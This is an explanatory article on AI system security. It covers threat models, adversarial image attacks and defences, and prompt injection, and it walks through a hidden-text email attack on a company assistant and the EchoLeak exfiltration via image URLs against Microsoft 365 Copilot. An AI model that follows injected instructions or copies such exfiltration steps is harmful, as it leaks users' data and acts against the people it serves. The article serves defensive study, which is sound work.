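# Protecting AI Systems' Integrity and Confidentiality Under Attack

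## What security means for an AI system

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with systems built on machine learning, such as chatbots, image classifiers and software assistants. An AI system is secure if it works as intended and keeps confidential data from people not entitled to it, even when someone is attacking it. Security differs from ordinary reliability because a system that rarely makes mistakes is still insecure if an outsider can make it give a wrong answer at will.

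### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Specialists divide security into three properties. Confidentiality means that only people and programs entitled to information can obtain it. Integrity means that nobody alters the data, the model or its behaviour without authorization. Availability means that the system works for its legitimate users when they need it.

The concepts of confidentiality, integrity and availability are older than modern AI. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes them from a US statute. It defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorized disclosure of information, a loss of integrity as its unauthorized modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as the disruption of access to it or use of it.

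That account of integrity covers only information, which is too narrow for a system that acts. An attacker can leave every stored record intact and still get the system to work for him. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), counts it as an integrity violation when an attacker forces a system to misperform and produce output that serves the attacker's purpose.

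The properties can differ greatly in importance within the same organisation. The 2004 standard has federal agencies rate the harm from losing each one as low, moderate or high. In NIST's worked example of a power plant, disclosing the live sensor readings would do no harm, but tampering with them or losing access to them would do severe harm. Investigative files held by a law enforcement body are rated high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two properties. A system that holds several kinds of information takes the highest rating among them for each property, so one sensitive database raises the rating of everything that shares a system with it.

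NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF 1.0, 2023) applies the same three properties to AI. It defines a secure AI system as one whose safeguards maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorized access and use. NIST is revising the framework, so this definition may change.

The same guide separates security from resilience. A resilient system can withstand unexpected events or changes in its environment, or degrade safely and gracefully when it has to, and then return to normal. Security includes resilience, but also covers avoiding, protecting against, responding to and recovering from attacks. For example, if a power cut takes down half the servers behind an online shop's support chatbot, the chatbot is resilient if it slows down, tells customers so and is back to full speed an hour later. If a thief instead spends a month secretly reading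 customers' addresses through the chatbot, the theft breaches confidentiality, but the chatbot still appears resilient because its service is never disrupted.

### How a language-model assistant works

A hypothetical company's AI assistant reads staff email, searches personnel records and sends messages. Ana, an employee, uses it to keep up with her email. Ben, a personnel manager, also uses it to look up other people's pay, leave and sick notes, which his job entitles him to see. Ana is entitled to see only her own record.

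At the centre of the assistant is a language model, a program that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. The pieces are tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks. In symbols, the model computes

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n;\ w)$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens so far and $w$ stands for the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the computation again, until the answer is complete. An attacker who wants a different answer from the model can change the tokens or change the weights.

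Those two routes correspond roughly to two periods in a model's life. During training, a developer adjusts the weights. Pre-training, the long first phase, uses text collected largely from the internet and continues until the model predicts the next token well. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of good answers, and often on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. During use, the weights normally stay fixed and only the tokens change. The boundary is not always clear, because a company may fine-tune a model again on its own documents. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the US research organisation MITRE, says that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume the model now contains that information and protect the model accordingly.

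A model's context is the text it takes in during use. It usually opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the application's developer ("You are the assistant of this company; answer briefly"), followed by the user's request. Many systems add retrieval, in which a separate search program finds documents relevant to the request and pastes them into the context, so the model can use material that was never in its training data.

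An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as sending mail or running code, in pursuit of a task. The company assistant is one. If Ben asks it to tell Ana how much leave she has left, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The software puts the system prompt and Ben's request into the context.
2. The model produces text that names the records search and gives Ana's name as the thing to look for.
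3. The software runs the search and adds the result to the context.
4. The model produces a short message to Ana, together with a call to the messaging tool.
5. The software sends the message, and the model produces a confirmation for Ben.

The model only produces text in this sequence. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, with whatever permissions the company gave it.

By step 4 the context contains the developer's instructions, Ben's request and a database record, all as one run of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of such applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. The equivalent for a language model is prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's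 instructions. That text may be in an email that the assistant was only asked to summarise.

### What there is to protect

The assistant has at least six parts that an attacker might want to read, change or disable.

- **Training data.** Developers collect it from sources they do not control and in quantities that nobody can read through. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for one very large model.
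- **Weights.** Whoever holds them can run the model, and whoever can alter them can alter its behaviour.
- **Instructions.** The system prompt may contain trade secrets or security rules.
- **Retrieved documents.** In the company, these are emails and personnel records. Outsiders write some of the emails.
- **User data.** This covers what Ana and Ben type, and the answers they get.
- **Tools.** The records search and the messaging function are the means by which a bad output becomes a bad event.

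Published guides sort these parts differently. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, separates a training environment from an operation environment and marks where each known attack occurs. Kressel and colleagues use four elements: the environment (infrastructure, network, computing power and storage), the platform (the operating system and application software), the model, and the data. They hold that an organisation must address every risk in at least one of the four. Their data element covers only training and tuning data, so the emails and personnel records that the assistant searches would presumably fall under storage. They are easy to overlook there, although they are the most sensitive things in the system.

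### What a breach would look like

Ana could breach confidentiality at the company by asking what a colleague earns and getting the figure. A stranger could also breach it by sending Ben an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant send the stranger a salary list. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same kind of attack, in which a model inside an email program forwards selected messages to the attacker's inbox. If someone sets up the records search carelessly and Ana sees the figure by accident, that is still an unauthorized disclosure, even though no one attacked the system.

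Integrity fails if someone changes Ana's record without authorization. It also fails if the records all stay correct but the assistant misreports them. An email might get the assistant to leave a complaint out of Ben's morning summary, or to send staff a message in Ben's name with a link to a fake login page. An attack can also spread. Vassilev and colleagues describe a worm written in ordinary language, an email that causes the assistant reading it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. The disclosure of the salary list to the stranger was also an integrity failure, since he had to steer the assistant to get it.

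An attacker can reduce availability by flooding the assistant with requests, which leaves Ana and Ben waiting. Less obviously, an email could give the assistant a long, pointless task to complete before it answers, or tell it that it may not use the records search. Without the search, the assistant still replies to Ben, but he cannot do his job.

### Threat models

Whether the assistant is secure depends on the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by these attributes, by the kind of system (predictive, such as a spam filter, or generative, such as a chatbot), and by whether the attack comes during training or use.

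The attacker's goals match the three properties. Vassilev and colleagues say "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", as is usual in machine-learning research, and they include under it the theft of details about the model itself. For generative systems they add a goal they call misuse enablement, in which a user gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. For example, Ana might persuade the assistant to draft a convincing fraud letter. The harm falls on whoever receives the letter, since no secret leaks and the company's service keeps running.

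For access, Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities against generative systems. Each has an obvious holder in the company's case.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Who has it at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send requests and see the answers | Ana, Ben and anyone with a stolen login |
| Resource control | Change material that the system takes in during use | Anyone who can send an employee an email |
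| Training data control | Add or change some training examples | Anyone whose web pages the model's developer collects |
| Model control | Change the weights | The developer, and any employee who may fine-tune the model |

Resource control is especially easy to get when an assistant reads incoming mail, because anyone can send it an email. Against many other systems, an attacker would have to work for it, for example by taking over a website.

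An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from complete, in white-box attacks, to almost none, in black-box attacks, where the attacker uses the same interface as everyone else. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but researchers also study white-box attacks to learn how a system and its defences hold up in the worst case. The worst case can also be realistic. If a company builds its assistant on a model whose weights anyone may download, an attacker can study those weights without breaking into anything.

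Attackers with the same goal can differ in access and knowledge. One threat model for the assistant is a stranger who wants salary data, can only send email and has never seen the system prompt. Another is Ana, who wants the same data, has a login and knows from daily use how the assistant reacts. A strict permission check on Ana's searches would stop her, but it would not stop the stranger's attack once the email reaches Ben's assistant, because Ben is allowed to run the search.

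Kiribuchi and colleagues criticize the NIST taxonomy for listing the same technique under several headings, which happens because one attack can serve several goals. Model poisoning alone has three identifiers. They sort attacks by technique instead, which gives eleven types. Their list is easier to use for checking a system one attack at a time, while NIST's arrangement by goal suits someone who starts, as the company would, from what it must not lose.

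### Why NIST treats these attacks separately

An ordinary intruder steals a password or exploits a programming error, and the owner closes that hole by changing the password or correcting the code. In the stranger's attack on Ben, the mail server delivers a valid email, the search runs under Ben's valid permissions, and the messaging tool sends a message as designed. The weakness is in how the model has learned to respond to certain text, so no single line of code contains it.

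Vassilev and colleagues use the term adversarial machine learning only for attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems, and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. AI systems are still vulnerable to those ordinary attacks. For example, a thief can break into a company's records database without manipulating the model.

The separation also has a practical reason. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors who base their criteria on traditional systems may miss threats specific to AI, partly because models often do not behave the same way twice and partly because nobody can read a model's weights as an auditor reads source code. NIST concedes on its *AI Research* web page, updated in August 2026, that existing frameworks cannot comprehensively address several kinds of machine-learning attack. It is developing sets of controls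 for particular uses, including single agents and assistants built on language models, based on its existing catalogue of security controls. Building on the existing controls seems right for the company, which still needs passwords and patches.

The border between AI security and ordinary software security is not sharp. Kiribuchi and colleagues include code injection, meaning hostile code hidden in a model file, but find no counterpart to it in the NIST index. It is conventional malware, but anyone who downloads models has to worry about it however it is classified.

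### The missing proof

Vassilev and colleagues also contrast machine learning with cryptography, where researchers can often prove, under stated conditions, that a method is secure. They note that the widely used learning algorithms have no proof of information-theoretic security, which in the strict sense means that a method withstands even an attacker with unlimited computing power. Most everyday encryption has a weaker guarantee, a proof that anyone who breaks it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve. Machine learning mostly lacks even this weaker kind of proof, so there is no mathematical guarantee, for example, that the company assistant will never send out a salary list in response to an email.

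Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rare without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack, though finding such a prompt may still take a great deal of effort. Engineers in avionics and cryptography use formal verification, a mathematical check that a program meets its specification, but the method is expensive and does not yet work for large models. Some narrower guarantees are possible. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training process outputs, provides one for training data, but it would not protect the personnel records that the assistant looks up during use.

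Most defences therefore rely on evidence that they have worked so far, which a new attack can overturn. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing, since it can prevent many attacks and make the rest take more effort than most attackers will make. They also suggest that designers assume a model exposed to malicious input can and will produce malicious output. For the company, that means deciding in advance what the assistant may do with Ben's permissions when an email succeeds in steering it.

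## Inputs altered to make a model misjudge them

Much of what researchers know about attacking a model through its input comes from work on image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "horse" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model misjudge it. A person still sees a horse in the altered picture, but the classifier returns "truck", often with high confidence. The attack violates integrity without changing the weights.

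*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early account of why this happens. It compared classifiers that do well on ordinary test pictures to a Potemkin village, a false front that works only for visitors who stay on the expected route. Some altered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were so close to the originals that people could not tell them apart. A picture that fooled one model often fooled others with a different design or different training data. An attacker can therefore prepare a picture on their own model and use it against another without access to its internals.

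### The search for the worst small change

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers. Developers score a model's mistakes with a loss function $L(w, x, y)$, which is high when the model with weights $w$ gives picture $x$ a low probability of having its correct label $y$. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as high as possible:

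$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The set $S$ is the attack budget. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number, so the attacker may alter every number in the picture, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means the attacker may move each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Some researchers instead limit the $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes to a few numbers or small changes to many.

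The attacker finds $\delta$ with the same tool that developers use for training. Training computes a gradient, which tells how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then moves the weights to lower the loss. An attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed and compute the gradient for the picture instead. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every number by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

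$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and resets any input value that has changed by more than the allowed amount to the nearest limit.

Neither method is certain to find the worst change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent 100,000 times from random points around each of five pictures to see how much it might miss. The restarts ended in different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

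### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the classifier takes four pixels with values from 0 to 1 and outputs "3" if the total is above zero and "7" if it is below. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 (about 8/255) lowers the total by decreasing the pixels with positive weights and increasing those with negative weights.

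| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.70 | 0.73 | −0.06 |

The original score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 0.1, so the classifier outputs "3". The four changes together lower the score by 0.24 to −0.14, which changes the output to "7". No single change would have been enough, since the largest lowers the score by only 0.09.

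The effect grows with the number of inputs. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the attack moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 numbers and an average weight of 0.5, that is 0.03 × 0.5 × 3,072, or about 46. A picture with a comfortable score of 10 would drop to −36. Random noise of the same size is far less harmful because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.5 and each number moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.8.

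Goodfellow and colleagues tested the gradient sign attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25 on the same scale, the attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people could still read them.

Researchers dispute whether linearity also explains the weakness of deep networks, which stack many layers with non-linear steps between them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly around any given input. If their explanation held, a picture and its altered version would lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.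 The gradient sign attack still works on deep networks, but its success does not settle why they are vulnerable.

A narrower version of the linear explanation may still hold. Most classifiers end with a linear classifier that works on features extracted by the earlier layers, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) attributes part of the weakness to this last step. In a network with ordinary training, Wang replaced the step with a rule that picks the class whose average features are nearest to the picture's. Under very small changes to the picture, the standard version's accuracy collapsed, while the version with the new rule stayed accurate. However, the new rule is worse at telling similar classes apart because it responds less to every difference in the features, including those that distinguish similar classes.

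### Training on the attacks

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on equal parts of ordinary digits and digits altered by the gradient sign method. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though it still assigned very high confidence to its remaining wrong answers. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates between 86% and 91%.

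Mądry and colleagues wrote the method as a minimum over weights of a maximum over changes:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part is the earlier attack, which finds the worst change to one picture. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of the result over all pictures, and the outer part looks for the weights that make this average as low as possible. In practice, the developer runs projected gradient descent on a batch of training pictures, adjusts the weights so the model does better on the altered versions, and repeats with the next batch.

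If the true inner maximum were small for every picture, no attack within the budget could succeed. Mądry and colleagues stressed this guarantee, but it holds only if the attack used in training comes close to the true maximum. It also covers only the chosen budget and the pictures on which the developer measured it.

The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attack, which was remarkable at the time. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a later public leaderboard, ranks defended models by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after a standard set of attacks, called AutoAttack, has tried to change its answer on each one. In an early edition of the list, from late 2020, Mądry's network has 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% ordinary accuracy, compared with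 0.00% and 94.78% for an undefended network. The defence thus lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by between seven and eight percentage points.

Adversarial training also takes more computing power than normal training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much.

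### The best results so far

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported that the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 was 75.28%. The model that achieved this dates from 2024, as do the newest entries on the whole list. Bunzel compared all 186 defended models in four of RobustBench's categories with undefended ones. CIFAR-100, in the third row below, has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes.

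| Pictures and budget | Robust accuracy of the top model | Its ordinary accuracy | Best undefended model | Average cost of defence, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

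The last column is the fairest measure of how much the defence reduces performance, because it compares each defended model with an undefended one of the same design. However, it rests on fewer models, with only ten exact matches for CIFAR-100. The best undefended model in each category usually has a different, more powerful design, so the gap to it overstates the performance lost to adversarial training, though a buyer would still face that gap.

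In the first row, the top model misclassifies 6.4% of the pictures without an attack and 24.7% under attack, so an attacker can make it misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. That may be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs, but a door lock that recognises faces would need to do much better.

More computing power alone will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and reached 74% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted curves to the results to predict how larger models would perform. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

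They estimate that people also do no better than about 90%. They showed volunteers the pictures that had fooled their best model and found that some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. In such cases the attack has changed what the picture shows, so the model's answer can't fairly be called a mistake. The study was small, but it suggests that a budget of 8/255 is too large for such tiny pictures and that 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target.

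### Defences that only hid the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient gives it no useful direction, even when small changes to the picture would fool the model. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A larger change that is still within the attacker's limit may push many pixels to the next level and change the model's answer.

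Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) how common this mistake was. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and found that seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unstable. When a step such as rounding had no useful gradient, their attack kept the step but computed the gradient from a smooth approximation of it. When a defence altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

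Ineffective defences still get published. The 2020 edition of RobustBench's list includes several with ordinary accuracy around 90% but robust accuracy between 0% and 2%, though it does not give the reason for each failure. The benchmark also restricts the kinds of model it accepts, because a defence that interferes with gradients can look stronger than it is under a standard attack.

Wang faced the same problem in 2026. The full version of Wang's defence combines the nearest-average rule with the standard last step, and its abrupt choice between classes disrupts the gradient. Wang therefore ran the attacks on several substitute models, including the network with its standard last step, and tried the resulting pictures on the defended model, since pictures altered to fool one model often fool another. This is a better test than attacking the defended model directly, but Wang designed both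 the defence and the test, and an outsider might find a stronger attack. Defences for language models have run into the same trouble when attackers adapt to them.

### A guarantee by majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids the race between attacks and defences because its protection is mathematically proven. The defender makes many copies of a picture and adds different random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.

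Let $p_A$ be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change has an $\ell_2$ distance below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

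Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the centre, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, about 0.64.

The reason is easiest to see with two labels. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and an attacker who alters the picture moves the centre of the cloud. The worst case for the defender is a straight boundary between the labels, at right angles to the direction of the attack. If 90% of the cloud lies on the correct side, its centre is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, which is a distance of 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. The attacker must move the centre that far to bring the vote to 50 to 50, and at least as far if the boundary has any other shape.

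The proof holds whatever the attacker knows and however clever his method is. It still leaves out a good deal:

- A radius of 0.64 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, it allows a change of about 3 steps out of 255 in each. The budget on RobustBench, 8 steps in every number, corresponds to an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74.
- The proof covers no other kind of alteration. A slight rotation can change many pixels by a large amount, and a sticker that turns a single colour value from 0 to 1 already exceeds the radius.
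- The vote may be wrong. The proof shows only that small changes will not alter the answer, so a picture that the model misjudges can get a certificate too.
- Nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly. The software estimates them from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee carries a small, chosen probability of error, and each answer takes many runs of the model instead of one.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers both accuracy and $p_A$. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the pictures. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about a third of a step. Researchers can therefore prove robustness only against changes much smaller than those attackers can make, even for the task researchers have studied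 most.

### Signs, glasses and screens

Outside the laboratory, attackers rarely control every pixel. They can put a sticker on a road sign, but they cannot choose the angle, distance or light in which a camera will see it. They therefore usually make a visible pattern in a small area rather than an invisible change, and adjust it until it works from many viewpoints. Drivers may take the sticker for dirt or graffiti. Vassilev and colleagues list well-known cases in which altered images caused self-driving cars to swerve into oncoming lanes, software to misread stop signs as speed limit signs, and recognition systems to misidentify people who wore glasses. A model with a high score on RobustBench has no particular protection against such attacks, because a sticker exceeds the perturbation budget in a small area.

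The problem now also affects office software that uses language models able to read images. The software turns a picture into a series of vectors and puts them into the model's context next to the text. An attacker can use the same search as before, this time to find a small change to the picture that makes the model likely to produce a particular piece of text, such as a call to a messaging tool. Many agents now work by taking screenshots and deciding where to click, so any picture on the screen can reach the model.

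Two papers from 2025 show that such attacks are practical. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues tested agents that use websites in 200 attack scenarios. They altered one image on a page, covering less than 5% of the page's pixels, in a way people would not notice. Depending on the agent, the attack reached its goal in up to 67% of the scenarios, including with agents that ran on commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have. In *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues targeted agents that operate a whole computer. They made image patches that could be placed in a desktop background or a social media post and would redirect the agent to a harmful website when they appeared in its screenshot. The patches worked across different user requests and screen layouts.

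The agents in both works ran on models that developers have since replaced, so the success rates do not carry over to current models. But the access that the attacks required has become easier to get. If the company's assistant browses suppliers' websites for Ben, anyone who can upload a product photograph to one of those sites can put an image in front of a model that has Ben's permissions. An attacker can also write readable instructions in the picture, which is a form of prompt injection that a limit on pixel changes does not prevent.

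### Why a small-change limit suits images better than text

An attack on images can be defined by a limit on pixel changes because small numerical changes usually preserve a picture's meaning. There are exceptions, such as the CIFAR-10 pictures that the volunteers no longer recognised, but the relationship is reliable enough to support attacks, training methods and proofs. Text has no such relationship between the size of a change and its effect on meaning. Inserting "not" into "The bank has approved this payment" reverses the meaning, while rewording the whole sentence can preserve it. A limit on the number of changed words would allow the insertion and forbid the rewording.

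Text also consists of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between "approved" and "refused". An attacker can use the gradient to pick out tokens worth replacing, but has to try out whole replacements. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector of numbers, which can be changed in small steps. A researcher can limit the size of those steps and use the same mathematics as for images. But most points within such a limit lie between real tokens, so no email could produce them, and an ordinary rewording of a sentence may lie far outside the limit.

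An assistant that reads email differs from an image classifier in an even more basic way, because its attacker has no genuine input to stay close to. In the image problem, the attacker starts from a genuine picture with a correct label and has to stay close to it, whereas a stranger who writes to Ben can send whatever he likes. Developers do train language models on hostile text, but the inner maximum would then range over every message that fits into the context, and no one can search that set as thoroughly as projected gradient descent searches the neighbourhood of a picture.

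## Instructions hidden in what a model reads

A stranger can try to steer the company's assistant by putting plain-English instructions in an email that it will read. This is prompt injection, which takes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types a request designed to override the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the model reads for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injection worries the company more because the attacker needs no login and the victim is a user who has done nothing wrong.

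### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Database programmers have a reliable defence against SQL injection, the older attack that prompt injection resembles. Suppose the company's staff directory has a search box for names. A careful program uses a prepared query instead of pasting what a visitor types into a database command. It first sends the command with a gap where the name belongs. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the name, so whatever the visitor types can only fill the gap. If a visitor types a command, the database searches for an employee with that name and finds nobody.

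The method works because database languages have a formal grammar that determines whether each character belongs to the command or to the data. A language model has no comparable step and processes every token with the same weights, whether it comes from the developer, Ana or the stranger. Developers put special tokens around each part of the context to label its origin, and their software can delete those tokens from incoming mail so that outsiders cannot forge them. But the labels are also input. The model has learned from examples to treat text differently depending on its label, and nothing in the computation forces it to do so.

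An email has to influence the assistant's output, or the assistant could not summarise it. But instructions and information often look the same. If an email to Ana says "Please send the signed form to Ben by Friday", that is an instruction to her and a fact that her assistant should report. If Ana then types "do what that email asks", it becomes an instruction that the assistant should carry out. A developer therefore can't train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document. The right response depends on who wrote the text and what Ana wants, and grammar alone can't determine either.

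### An email to Ana

Suppose the stranger wants Ana's next salary. He sends her an email that looks like a training company's newsletter and adds a paragraph in white type on a white background. Ana cannot see it, but the software that extracts the text of her emails treats it like any other paragraph. The attack then goes roughly like this:

1. Ana asks the assistant what came in overnight.
2. The software fetches her new emails and adds their full text to the context, including the white paragraph.
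3. That paragraph contains instructions to write to the personnel manager in Ana's name and to leave the newsletter out of the summary. The model follows them and produces a call to the messaging tool.
4. The software checks whether Ana may send messages to Ben. She may, so it sends him a request to pay her salary into a new account.
5. The model produces an accurate summary of the other emails.

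Ana sees a useful summary, and Ben sees a message from Ana's account. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, because an attacker has tricked it into using its legitimate permissions to do something the attacker lacks permission to do.

The attack may well fail, because the model may ignore the paragraph or Ben may phone Ana before he changes anything. But the stranger loses almost nothing if it does, and he can send other versions to other employees.

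### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a working attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails, chats and files. They named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Its number in the public register of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions, but the instructions in the email were addressed to the human recipient and did not mention AI, so the detector let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retrieval system put the email into the context next to internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote sensitive information from those documents into the web address of an image. The employee's browser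 then tried to load the image, which sent out the address with the information in it. Microsoft's page blocked images from unknown websites, but the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft service that the page allowed.

The employee did not have to click on anything. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) still uses the case as the standard example of data theft without any action by the user. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. Customers did not have to install anything, and Microsoft said it knew of none that had been attacked.

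EchoLeak depended on a weakness at each stage. Engineers can fix the last one, the automatic loading of images, with conventional software. The model's tendency to follow instructions in a retrieved email is much harder to remove, and a different email might exploit it to send data out by another route.

### What is known of criminal use

Researchers have shown many times that injection works on commercial products. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites demonstration attacks by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on ChatGPT's long-term memory, OpenAI's browser agent Operator and the programming agent Devin.

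There is less public evidence that people use hidden instructions in real attacks. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found them in 17 research preprints, where they were meant to make AI reviewers praise the papers. This was dishonest, but it was not organised crime. In 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam web page with hidden text aimed at an AI system that screens advertisements. Cross cites an IBM estimate of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. If the estimate is sound, companies are already losing money this way, but we can't tell from an average how often it happens or who is responsible.

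The small number of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a victim like Ana would see a normal summary, and Ben would look for a stolen password first.

### Defences in and around the model

**Ranking instructions by source.** Developers train models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's rules come before the user's requests and text from emails or web pages has no authority of its own. They present the model with many conflicts between these sources and reward it for following the higher-ranking one. This works very well against direct injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.99% success rate for Astra, the company's flagship model, in tests where a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions.

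A hierarchy only helps if the model recognises where an instruction comes from, so attackers write text that looks like a message from the developer. The hierarchy also doesn't help when the injected instruction doesn't conflict with any other instruction. If Ana asks the assistant to tidy her inbox, an injected instruction to archive a particular message looks like part of the job.

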